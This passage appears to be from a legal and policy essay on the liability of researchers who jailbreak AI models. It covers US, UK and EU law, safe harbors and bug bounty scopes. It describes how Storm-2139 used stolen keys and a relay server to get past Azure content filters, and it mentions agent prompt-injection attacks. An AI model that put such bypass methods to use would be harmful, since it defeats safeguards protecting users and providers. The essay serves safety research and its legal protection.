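When a researcher reaches a model through an intermediary, it is less clear whose authorization matters. The Act concerns access to a computer, and on Bedrock the computers belong to AWS. Anthropic might still sue if it suffered a loss, but it would have trouble arguing that the researcher accessed AWS's computers without authorization when AWS issued the key. A researcher who uses a router relies on the router's permission to use the host's computers. If the host has told the router to keep that researcher out, the permission may no longer cover the researcher, even though the router's key still works.

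The $5,000 threshold also helps small studies. At $150 an hour, a company would need about 33 hours of investigation to reach it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the losses that the Act covers as technological harms, such as corrupted files, so a company may struggle to count the cost of bad publicity toward the threshold. X's claim under the same Act failed partly for this reason. The threshold limits lawsuits but doesn't apply to every prosecution, though the Justice Department has a policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

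### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft has already used these laws against people who got around an AI model's safeguards. It sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, Storm-2139, altered AI services, resold access to them, and gave buyers instructions for making illicit content, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

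This account comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), so it is one side's allegations. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to produce forbidden images on Azure OpenAI. The keys had been stolen, some from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group responsible had built an image-making program and a relay server that sent users' requests to Azure with the stolen keys attached. Its users made thousands of harmful images at the expense of the customers who owned the keys. The known use of those keys ended in September 2024, after Microsoft replaced them.

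The complaint named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the UK and Vietnam, and listed others by alias or number. Microsoft dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to bring them again.

Most of Microsoft's seven claims would be a poor fit for a researcher who pays for an account.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | How it would fit a researcher with a paid account |
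|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorization, using stolen keys | Poorly, since the key is genuine |
| Copyright law: circumvention | Use of stolen keys, and getting around content filters | Only the part about filters |
| Copyright law: trafficking in tools | Building and supplying software for circumvention | Possibly, if the researcher releases a jailbreak tool |
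| False designation of origin | Harmful images with Microsoft's trademark in their metadata | Poorly, unless the researcher circulates such images |
| Racketeering | A group committing wire fraud and access-device fraud | Not at all |
| Trespass to chattels | Burdening Microsoft's computers without permission | Poorly, for a few hundred paid requests |
| Interference with contracts | Draining paying customers' accounts | Not at all |

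The complaint quotes Microsoft's terms at length but contains no claim for breach of contract. The defendants had gained access with other people's keys. Against a researcher, breach of contract would be the obvious claim, and the other claims would be hard to prove.

Microsoft sued three of the unnamed defendants over alleged unlawful access, though it does not accuse them of making anything that broke its rules. A person who uses a stolen key to make a harmless image may therefore face a computer-misuse claim that would not fit a researcher who uses a paid key to make a forbidden one.

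This case should worry researchers who use unauthorized resellers, because someone who sends prompts through a relay of unknown origin with someone else's credentials looks a lot like those three defendants. However, nobody has shown that the shadow APIs behind the 187 papers used stolen keys, and Microsoft alleges that the users in its case acted knowingly. An honest buyer would have a good defense, but it would be harder to believe if the access was suspiciously cheap or the seller hid their identity.

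One of the complaint's legal theories could apply to legitimate research. In addition to the use of stolen keys, Microsoft alleges that getting around its content filters itself violates copyright law. It also complains that the group's program detected and reported which prompts the filters rejected, as any software that counts refusals does.

By January 2025, a judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the group used, according to Law360's running page on the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). That order did not settle whether defeating a filter is illegal, and no published ruling in the case appears to have done so since.

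### Copyright law and the refused exemption

The copyright claims rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress wrote mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The word "bypass" describes a jailbreak well, but it is less clear whether a safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work.

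Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed in 2023, but it was unclear whether it covered tests for problems such as racial bias. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, joined the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy in asking for the proposed exemption to cover other harmful outputs too.

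The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that a group of academics supported the petition, and that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, backed one for AI research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

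Opponents of the exemption included an association of app makers and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Those organizations feared that people would use the exemption to unlock disc players that contained AI. They also argued that getting past a model's guardrails "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work". The same argument is also a good defense for a researcher accused of circumvention.

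The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal, although she called the research socially important and thought it probably infringed no copyright. One reason was that researchers had to show that section 1201 was holding them back, and she concluded that the real obstacle was "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms". She based this partly on evidence from the supporters, who had cited the safe harbor paper, in which Longpre and colleagues warned that legal protection would not stop companies from suspending accounts.

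The second reason was that the research probably did not fall under section 1201. The supporters had pointed to account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and safeguards against harmful output. The Register was not convinced that any of these controlled access to a copyrighted work. It wasn't clear that the models were protected by copyright, or that someone who exchanges text with an online service gains access to the model behind it.

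HackerOne briefly raised a concern about models running on platforms that the model's copyright owner does not control, where the owner might welcome research but the platform might not. The U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence of this problem in the record and did not pursue it further. Section 1201 refers to the authority of the copyright owner. On Bedrock, Anthropic might own any copyright in Claude while AWS owns the copyright in its own filter, so even under section 1201 a researcher might need consent from both.

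The Librarian adopted the recommendation to refuse the exemption, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) took effect on 28 October 2024. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets the decision as confirming that three common practices do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. This is a supporter's reading, because Harley Geiger, who wrote the piece with Chopra, had argued for the exemption at the hearing. Geiger and Chopra also warn that the decision created no safe harbor and that researchers may still face claims under the CFAA.

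A court does not have to follow the Copyright Office. Four months after the refusal, Microsoft took a different view from the Office in an amended complaint, arguing that its filtering software is itself a creative work and that the defendants gained access to parts of its Azure software by getting around the filters. The second claim is doubtful, because the filter still processes a prompt that it fails to block, and the sender sees no more of the filter's code than someone whose prompt was blocked.

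Even a successful petition would have permitted only the act of circumvention, because these exemptions don't lift the separate ban on distributing tools for it. A researcher could have used a jailbreak program under the exemption and still faced a claim for posting it online.

The next round of exemptions is under review and will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due in August 2026, and the Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its summary names only a few of the subjects, including repair, so it is unclear from the summary whether AI research is among them. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

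The existing exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Blaze and Bellovin, 2026) asked the Copyright Office to keep it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Renewal would help researchers who study security flaws in AI software, but the exemption still wouldn't cover a study of whether a model gives racist advice.

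### The Computer Misuse Act in the UK

A researcher has fewer arguments against liability under British law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act can apply to someone in London who tests a model running in Virginia.

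The Act defines access to include using a program, which is broader than the American idea of entering an off-limits area. Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent from someone who does. A prosecutor could argue that jailbreaks are a different kind of access from ordinary prompts, and that AWS and Anthropic consented only to the latter. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not extend to others. The researcher could reply that a jailbreak is the same kind of access, used in a way the company dislikes. British courts have not clearly answered this question for AI models.

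Legal exposure also depends on what the researcher knew. A researcher who sincerely believed that the test was allowed has a defense, but it would be hard to maintain after accepting terms that plainly forbid jailbreaks. It would be harder still if the researcher had asked for permission, been refused, and gone ahead anyway, which gives researchers an unfortunate incentive not to ask.

The Act has no defense for research in the public interest, though security professionals have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. The announcement did not change the law. A defense limited to vulnerabilities might leave out much AI research, because the fact that a model will write propaganda may not count as a vulnerability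 in the way that a method of stealing other customers' chats obviously does.

### Testing for child abuse images

When a researcher tests whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images, the output itself can be illegal however the researcher obtained it. In England and Wales it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A legitimate reason can be a defense to possessing such an image, but not to making one. A tester whose prompt produces such an image has arguably made it. The law therefore discouraged developers and child-protection groups from checking whether a model could produce this material before criminals found out.

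In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child abuse material, subject to conditions on how they work. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The foundation recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

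The scheme protects only people the government has designated, so an academic without a designation is not covered, even with a good research plan. Permission from AWS or Anthropic would not help either, because a company can consent to an attack on its own systems but cannot make other criminal acts legal.

US federal law has no comparable scheme. It prohibits producing or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. Someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defense to a possession charge. That defense might protect a researcher who got such an image by accident, but it would not cover a study designed to produce them. Courts still dispute how far the Constitution protects private possession of wholly synthetic images, so relying on that protection would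 be risky for a researcher.

Researchers can sometimes study the risk without making any images. If the system lets them stop before it generates anything, they can check whether the model accepts or refuses a request. They can also examine text alone, as Kowal and colleagues did. These methods show less about what an image model can produce. Anyone who needs to know that should get legal advice before sending the first prompt.

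### One test under each law

Suppose a researcher at an American university sends 500 published jailbreak prompts to Claude on Bedrock. The researcher uses the university's paid account and asks nobody for permission. Sixty prompts succeed, each producing text. The researcher publishes the success rate but none of the harmful replies.

| Law | Exposure on these facts | What courts have dealt with | What is only feared |
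|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: direct damages | A probable breach, but little loss | X's failed suit against a research group | A claim over a jailbreak study |
| Contract: indemnity | Uncapped, but no outsider has an obvious claim | Ordinary commercial indemnities | A researcher paying a developer's legal bill |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak case against the researcher | Rules about purpose, in *Van Buren*; access after a warning, in *Power Ventures* | Treating a jailbreak as unauthorized access |
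| Section 1201 | Weak case, given the Copyright Office's view | Microsoft's claim over filters, with no known ruling on it | The same claim against a paying customer |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | None without a link to the UK; uncertain for a researcher based there | Employees who looked at data they had no authority to see | Prosecution for a jailbreak |
| Law on abuse images | None, because the output is text | Many prosecutions over images | Prosecution of a safety tester |

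Section 1201 shows why a weak claim can still frighten people. It allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of any loss. If a court rejected the Copyright Office's view and counted every successful jailbreak as an act, the range would be

$$60 \times \$200 = \$12{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad 60 \times \$2{,}500 = \$150{,}000.$$

Microsoft has asked for $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts, which comes to at least $500,000 at the lowest rate and $6.25 million at the highest. A judge can reduce the award if the defendant had no reason to think the conduct was illegal, and the Copyright Office's published opinion would be good evidence of that. But a researcher might have to pay a lawyer for months before a judge considered the point, so a threatening letter could end a study even if the researcher would probably have won in court.

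Small changes to the facts would affect the legal risk more than sending another 500 prompts would. If AWS had already banned the researcher and told them to stay away, the computer-misuse claim would be much more plausible. If the researcher had knowingly used a reseller's stolen key, the case would resemble the one Microsoft brought. Printing the sixty replies could give an outsider a reason to sue, and the uncapped indemnity would then become relevant.

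## Good faith and safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise by a company or a prosecutor not to punish research that meets certain conditions. The main condition is nearly always good faith. The promise is meant to remove researchers' fear of lawsuits and bans before a study begins.

### What counts as good faith

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

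According to *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the person intended to do good-faith security research and that their conduct consisted of it. A researcher who means well but sends a hospital's chatbot so many prompts that patients can't use it could still fail the second condition.

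The Justice Department also told prosecutors that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms does not by itself justify federal charges. That helps a researcher whose jailbreak study doesn't count as security research. But JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* warns that the policy gives researchers no firm assurance against liability, because it does not affect civil claims and companies can still sue.

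HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* is a ready-made policy for companies that use its platform. A company that adopts it treats good-faith security research as authorized and promises not to sue or take other legal action over it. The statement's definition of such research is almost the same as the Justice Department's. GitLab, Yahoo and the travel site Kayak tried it first, according to Computer Weekly, and it is now the default for new HackerOne programs. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of a security-testing tool, found the statement in 171 of 590 programs (29%).

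HackerOne adds in its guidance that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practices. That is better than leaving the decision to the company, but there seems to be no one to settle a serious dispute.

### Harm that is not a security flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that Claude gives worse medical advice to patients who make spelling mistakes. The finding matters, but it is hard to call a security flaw because nobody has broken into anything. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, similarly said that the Justice Department's policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

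Security safe harbors also fit AI research badly because they allow too little testing. IBM's policy lets researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm that it exists (IBM, 2025). Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, likewise limits them to what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability. One successful jailbreak proves that a model can fail, but a researcher who wants to measure how often it fails on a set of 500 prompts has to send all 500, which neither rule clearly allows.

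On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched a separate promise for AI testing, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It covers tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs, ways around its safeguards, and its robustness, so a researcher no longer has to argue that a biased answer is a security flaw. According to HackerOne (2026), adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

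| | Justice Department policy | Gold Standard Safe Harbor | AI Research Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Federal prosecutors | Each company that adopts it | Each company that adopts it |
| Research covered | Security flaws | Security flaws | AI behavior, including harmful or biased output |
| Protects against | Federal computer-misuse charges | Legal action by the adopter | Legal action by the adopter |
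| Account bans | Not covered | No specific promise | No specific promise |

An exemption from the terms should remove the company's reason for a ban, but a classifier can still flag the prompts. The researcher may therefore need to tell the abuse team about the testing, even when the company has adopted the AI version of the safe harbor.

It is unclear whether any major developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Companies that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne program page, where researchers can check for it. The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but being a customer does not commit a company to the safe harbor. pwnkit's count did not cover the AI version.

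The safe harbor binds only the organization that adopts it, and covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls. A hospital that adopts it for a chatbot built with Claude on Bedrock does not bind Anthropic or AWS by doing so. The safe harbor also doesn't change which systems a program has opened to testing.

### The argument for two promises

In March 2024, almost two years before HackerOne's AI safe harbor, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that AI developers protect good-faith research from lawsuits and bans. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the accompanying open letter.

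Longpre and colleagues start their argument from the need for independent testing. They doubt that a developer's own safety team can be large or diverse enough to represent users around the world. Outsiders had already found, for example, that safeguards could fail in less widely spoken languages. Outsiders also find it hard to reproduce the internal tests that developers report, and a company has an interest in favorable results. The case for independent testing is the strongest part of the argument, but it shows only that some outsiders should test, not that everyone should be allowed to.

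The team then argues that fear of bans and lawsuits deters those outsiders. Besides the suspensions it knew of, it cites Midjourney's terms, which warned anyone whose knowing copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It also cites OpenAI's claim in court that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its copyright case. Researchers reported delaying studies, choosing milder topics, and sharing findings only with close contacts.

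These reports came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Academics still publish many jailbreak papers, which could suggest that few researchers are deterred. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they study. That is plausible, but they give no figures. Some deterrence almost certainly exists, but its size is unknown because studies that never began are hard to count.

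Although company-run research programs could in principle solve the problem, Longpre and colleagues argue that they do not, because the company chooses who gets in, some applicants never hear back, and people with contacts inside the company seem to do better. Members of OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, for example, have limited independence. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions the tests and decides who does them, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. They can be excellent testers and still be unable to choose an awkward question and pursue it for six months.

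Developers should promise both not to sue and not to ban, because either promise alone leaves the other risk in place.

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would not threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims for circumvention under copyright law, and waive any conflicting terms. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not decide alone what counts as good faith.

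The technical safe harbor is weaker because a company would promise only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. But it would also promise not to restrict research for being against its interests, to review applications independently and on time, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts it had wrongly penalized.

In return, researchers could test for behavior that the usage policy forbids, but would accept several duties:

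- Test only systems that the company has included.
- Report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal.
- Avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for other users.
- Stop testing if a flaw exposes other people's data, report it immediately, and delete all copies.

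Companies have good reasons to make these promises, but several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to act. They noted that an existing bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would protect research on social media but probably not research on Google Cloud, AWS, Azure or OpenAI's API.

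### Objections to a safe harbor

Abusers can also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did rather than who they said they were. If a fraudster used Claude to write scam messages, a court that examined the facts afterwards would reject the fraudster's claim to be a researcher, because the fraudster had reported no flaw and had harmed the recipients.

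This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence, but less well for account bans. An abuser may already have the answer they wanted by the time a reviewer discovers that their supposed study does not exist. Longpre and colleagues therefore combine later review with their proposed register of researchers. A company could suspend an unregistered account immediately. For a registered one, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden prompts matched the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If it still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. Researchers could still be suspended quickly under this proposal, but they would have a way to regain access.

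Testing can also produce dangerous material. If a researcher gets a model to write accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, those instructions exist on the researcher's laptop and perhaps in a company's logs. A published method could also help people who would not have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway.

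A more convincing reply is that a safe harbor can limit what researchers do with the results. They can report how often a jailbreak worked without printing the dangerous answers, and keep the method confidential for the agreed 90 days. Longpre and colleagues also accept that a company's promise covers only civil claims, so it would not protect someone who made illegal images from prosecution. Even so, 90 days may be too short for a jailbreak that would help someone make a weapon and that the developer cannot fix. The clause on illegal disclosure would cover some such cases but perhaps not all.

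Companies also say they can't vet everyone, and a small intermediary has even less time for this than OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers instead. They point to the University of Michigan, which has acted as the trusted intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Each approving institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them, which would give it a reason to check applicants carefully.

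This would save companies a lot of work, but they would still have influence through their choice of partners, and Longpre and colleagues warn that they might exclude organizations that criticize them. It would also do little for a capable researcher without a university affiliation. An appeal could help such a researcher. The proposal suggests a deadline of about 30 days and, ideally, an independent reviewer, though 30 days is a long time when the safeguards of the model being studied may change every week.

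Longpre and colleagues concede that they have not fully addressed the objections to their proposal, and that its effects on misuse need more empirical study. The case for the legal promise is stronger than the case for the technical one, which depends on how well someone checks the applicants. A company that promises not to sue honest researchers can still close an abuser's account within minutes.

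### What developers have promised

Seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, including a promise to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few of the companies had kept that promise.

OpenAI made the clearest change by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. According to the proposal's own summary, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed deliberate adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research and kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

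In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, a follow-up paper by 34 authors called for researcher protections and shared systems for reporting flaws.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most explicit promise against retaliation comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to their most advanced models after release. That includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless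 the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment.

A person or organization counts as independent and external only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their prompts or results without permission, and may use the results only to assess and reduce serious risks.

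Signatories also "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
2. They do not intentionally access or misuse sensitive user data in violation of EU law.
3. They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
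4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

This covers both of the protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted, since closing an account is an obvious form of technical retaliation. It may not cover automated suspensions, because "retaliation" suggests a motive and a classifier has none. But if a company learned why the classifier had flagged an evaluator's account and still kept it closed, it would have trouble claiming that the closure was accidental.

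A bigger limit is who counts as an evaluator. The promise refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the people the company selected and gave access to. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and starts testing might meet the definition of independence, but relying on the Code would be risky because the company didn't select them.

A separate part of the Code, which also concerns invited testers, covers tests done as part of a company's own risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outsiders assess a model unless it is comparably safe to an earlier one or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

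The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and OpenRouter are not on the list.

Amazon's signature on the Code does not by itself protect evaluators whom Anthropic selects to test Claude through Bedrock. The safety chapter applies to companies as providers of their own most advanced models, and Anthropic is the provider of Claude. The ban on retaliation could be read as applying to every signatory, whoever chose the evaluator, but the surrounding text is about each company's duties for its own model. Anthropic can avoid the problem by giving its evaluators access through its own API, which the Code allows.

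The Code is also not a contract with researchers. If a signatory broke the promise, an evaluator could complain to the EU's AI Office but probably could not sue on the basis of the Code alone.

### The developer has a safe harbor but the platform does not

Suppose Anthropic adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbor and includes Claude in its program, but AWS does not adopt it. A researcher then sends 500 jailbreak prompts to Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic has promised not to sue and has relaxed its own terms, but AWS can still enforce its ban on circumventing safeguards and suspend the researcher's account.

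Companies that offer safe harbors acknowledge this limit. GitHub, for example, warns researchers in its *Rules of Engagement* that "We cannot bind any third party". Anthropic would have to support the researcher if AWS sued, but that support may be modest. In a similar situation, IBM promises only to make it known that it authorized the research. A statement like that would be good evidence of the researcher's motives, but it would not cover legal fees or count as consent from AWS.

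The reverse case, where AWS adopts the safe harbor and Anthropic does not, is harder to judge. Claude on Bedrock might count as a system that AWS "controlled", because AWS runs it. AWS could then promise not to act against the researcher, but Anthropic would keep its rights under its own contract, so the researcher would need Anthropic's permission whichever channel they used. If only Anthropic adopts the safe harbor, the simplest solution is to run the study on Anthropic's own API.

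### The researcher opens a new account after a ban

A researcher might open a second account and send a few prompts to check whether a company has fixed a flaw. If the purpose is honest, the prompts harm nobody and the flaw concerns security, this could still be good-faith research under the Justice Department's definition. The department also said that fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites do not by themselves justify charges.

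A researcher who has been personally banned is in a different position from someone who uses a false name on a job site, who usually hasn't been told to stay away. The Justice Department focuses its computer-misuse cases partly on defendants who were "not authorized at all" to use a computer, and a personal ban could put the researcher in that group. The good-faith exemption may also not apply if the study is about bias rather than security. The company can sue regardless of what prosecutors decide.

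A safe harbor would probably protect the tests that the researcher ran before the ban, since HackerOne does not let companies remove protection retroactively. It would be much harder to argue that it covered the new account. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers be able to appeal and be reinstated, not that they be free to return without asking. That is reasonable if the company offers an appeal. If it doesn't, as in Boucher's case, a researcher acting in good faith has no safe way to check the fix personally and would do better to ask an authorized colleague to repeat the test.

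### The tester publishes before a fix

A researcher can publish before the company has fixed the problem and still be acting in good faith, but the safe harbors differ on how long the researcher must wait. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak on day 0 and publishes the full method on day 60, and the company fixes the problem on day 100.

| Standard | When the researcher can publish | Protected on day 60? |
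|---|---|---|
| EU Code | After 30 business days at most (about day 42), unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary | Yes, for a selected evaluator |
| 2024 proposal | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No, if the usual period applies |
| IBM's policy | After a reasonable time that IBM defines; it recommends at least 30 days after a fix (day 130) | Probably not |
| Justice Department policy | No fixed deadline | Depends on the purpose and the harm |

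IBM's approach gives the company the most control, because the recommended 30 days don't start until the company releases a fix. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing.

The 2024 proposal asks researchers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential, but does not ask them to hide its existence. A paper published on day 60 that reported 60 successes in 500 attempts, without the prompts or the replies, would probably comply. Publishing the working prompts then would break the duty of confidentiality, even if the researcher sincerely thought only embarrassment would get the company to act.

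## Coordinated disclosure when a flaw has several owners

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. In software, this often involves one researcher and one vendor. A flaw found through an intermediary may involve the model's developer, a cloud platform and a routing service, each with its own reporting form, secrecy rules and definition of a flaw.

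### Disclosure policies and bounties

Under a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company accepts reports and sets rules for testing, but pays nothing. Under an open bug bounty, it also pays for valid reports from anyone who follows the rules. An invitation-only bounty is limited to people the company selects, who often get to test something that other customers can't, such as an unreleased safeguard.

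Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted them as valid findings.

Google excluded jailbreaks from its program, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI excluded some problems because it could not fix them directly. These are fair reasons to keep jailbreaks out of a program designed to fix security holes one at a time, but jailbreaks could still be harmful.

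### What a scope authorizes

A bounty program authorizes only the tests listed in its scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions, but only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's own apps. Sending the same prompt to GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter would have been outside the program.

A scope can also depend on when a test is run and who runs it. Microsoft ran a bounty for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a particular hacking event could earn its awards. Someone who ran the same test on 19 March would have had to rely on Microsoft's general testing rules.

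"Out of scope" sometimes means only that the company won't pay for a report. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its open bounty but asks anyone who encounters one to email the details. Google also wants people to report jailbreaks, using the reporting tools in its products. Welcoming reports of a flaw does not by itself give people permission to look for it.

### Current programs compared

The open programs mostly exclude jailbreaks, while the invitation-only ones pay for the most serious kinds.

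| Program | Open to | Jailbreaks in scope? | What participants test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Anyone, by application | No | OpenAI's products | Varies |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, July 2026 | Selected applicants | Universal ones, for biology | GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's open bounty, May 2026 | Anyone eligible | No | Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Varies |
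| Anthropic's safety bounty, 2025 | Selected researchers | Universal ones, for weapons | An unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |
| Google's AI bounty, 2025 | Anyone eligible | No | Google's AI products | $30,000 |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty, April 2026 | Anyone eligible | Usually not, unless other users' security is at risk | Consumer versions of Copilot | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |
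| Amazon's Nova bounty, 2025–2026 | Invited researchers | Yes, if they affect security | Amazon's Nova models | Varies |

OpenAI's open program mainly covers agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It pays for attacks in which text from an outsider takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The separate biology program doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's first bounty of this kind, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered only ChatGPT agent.

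In 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks that defeated a safeguard it had not yet released. The following year it raised the maximum to $25,000 in a new program, which started with people from the earlier one (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). For the new program, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past Claude's safeguards across many topics, and it sought those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

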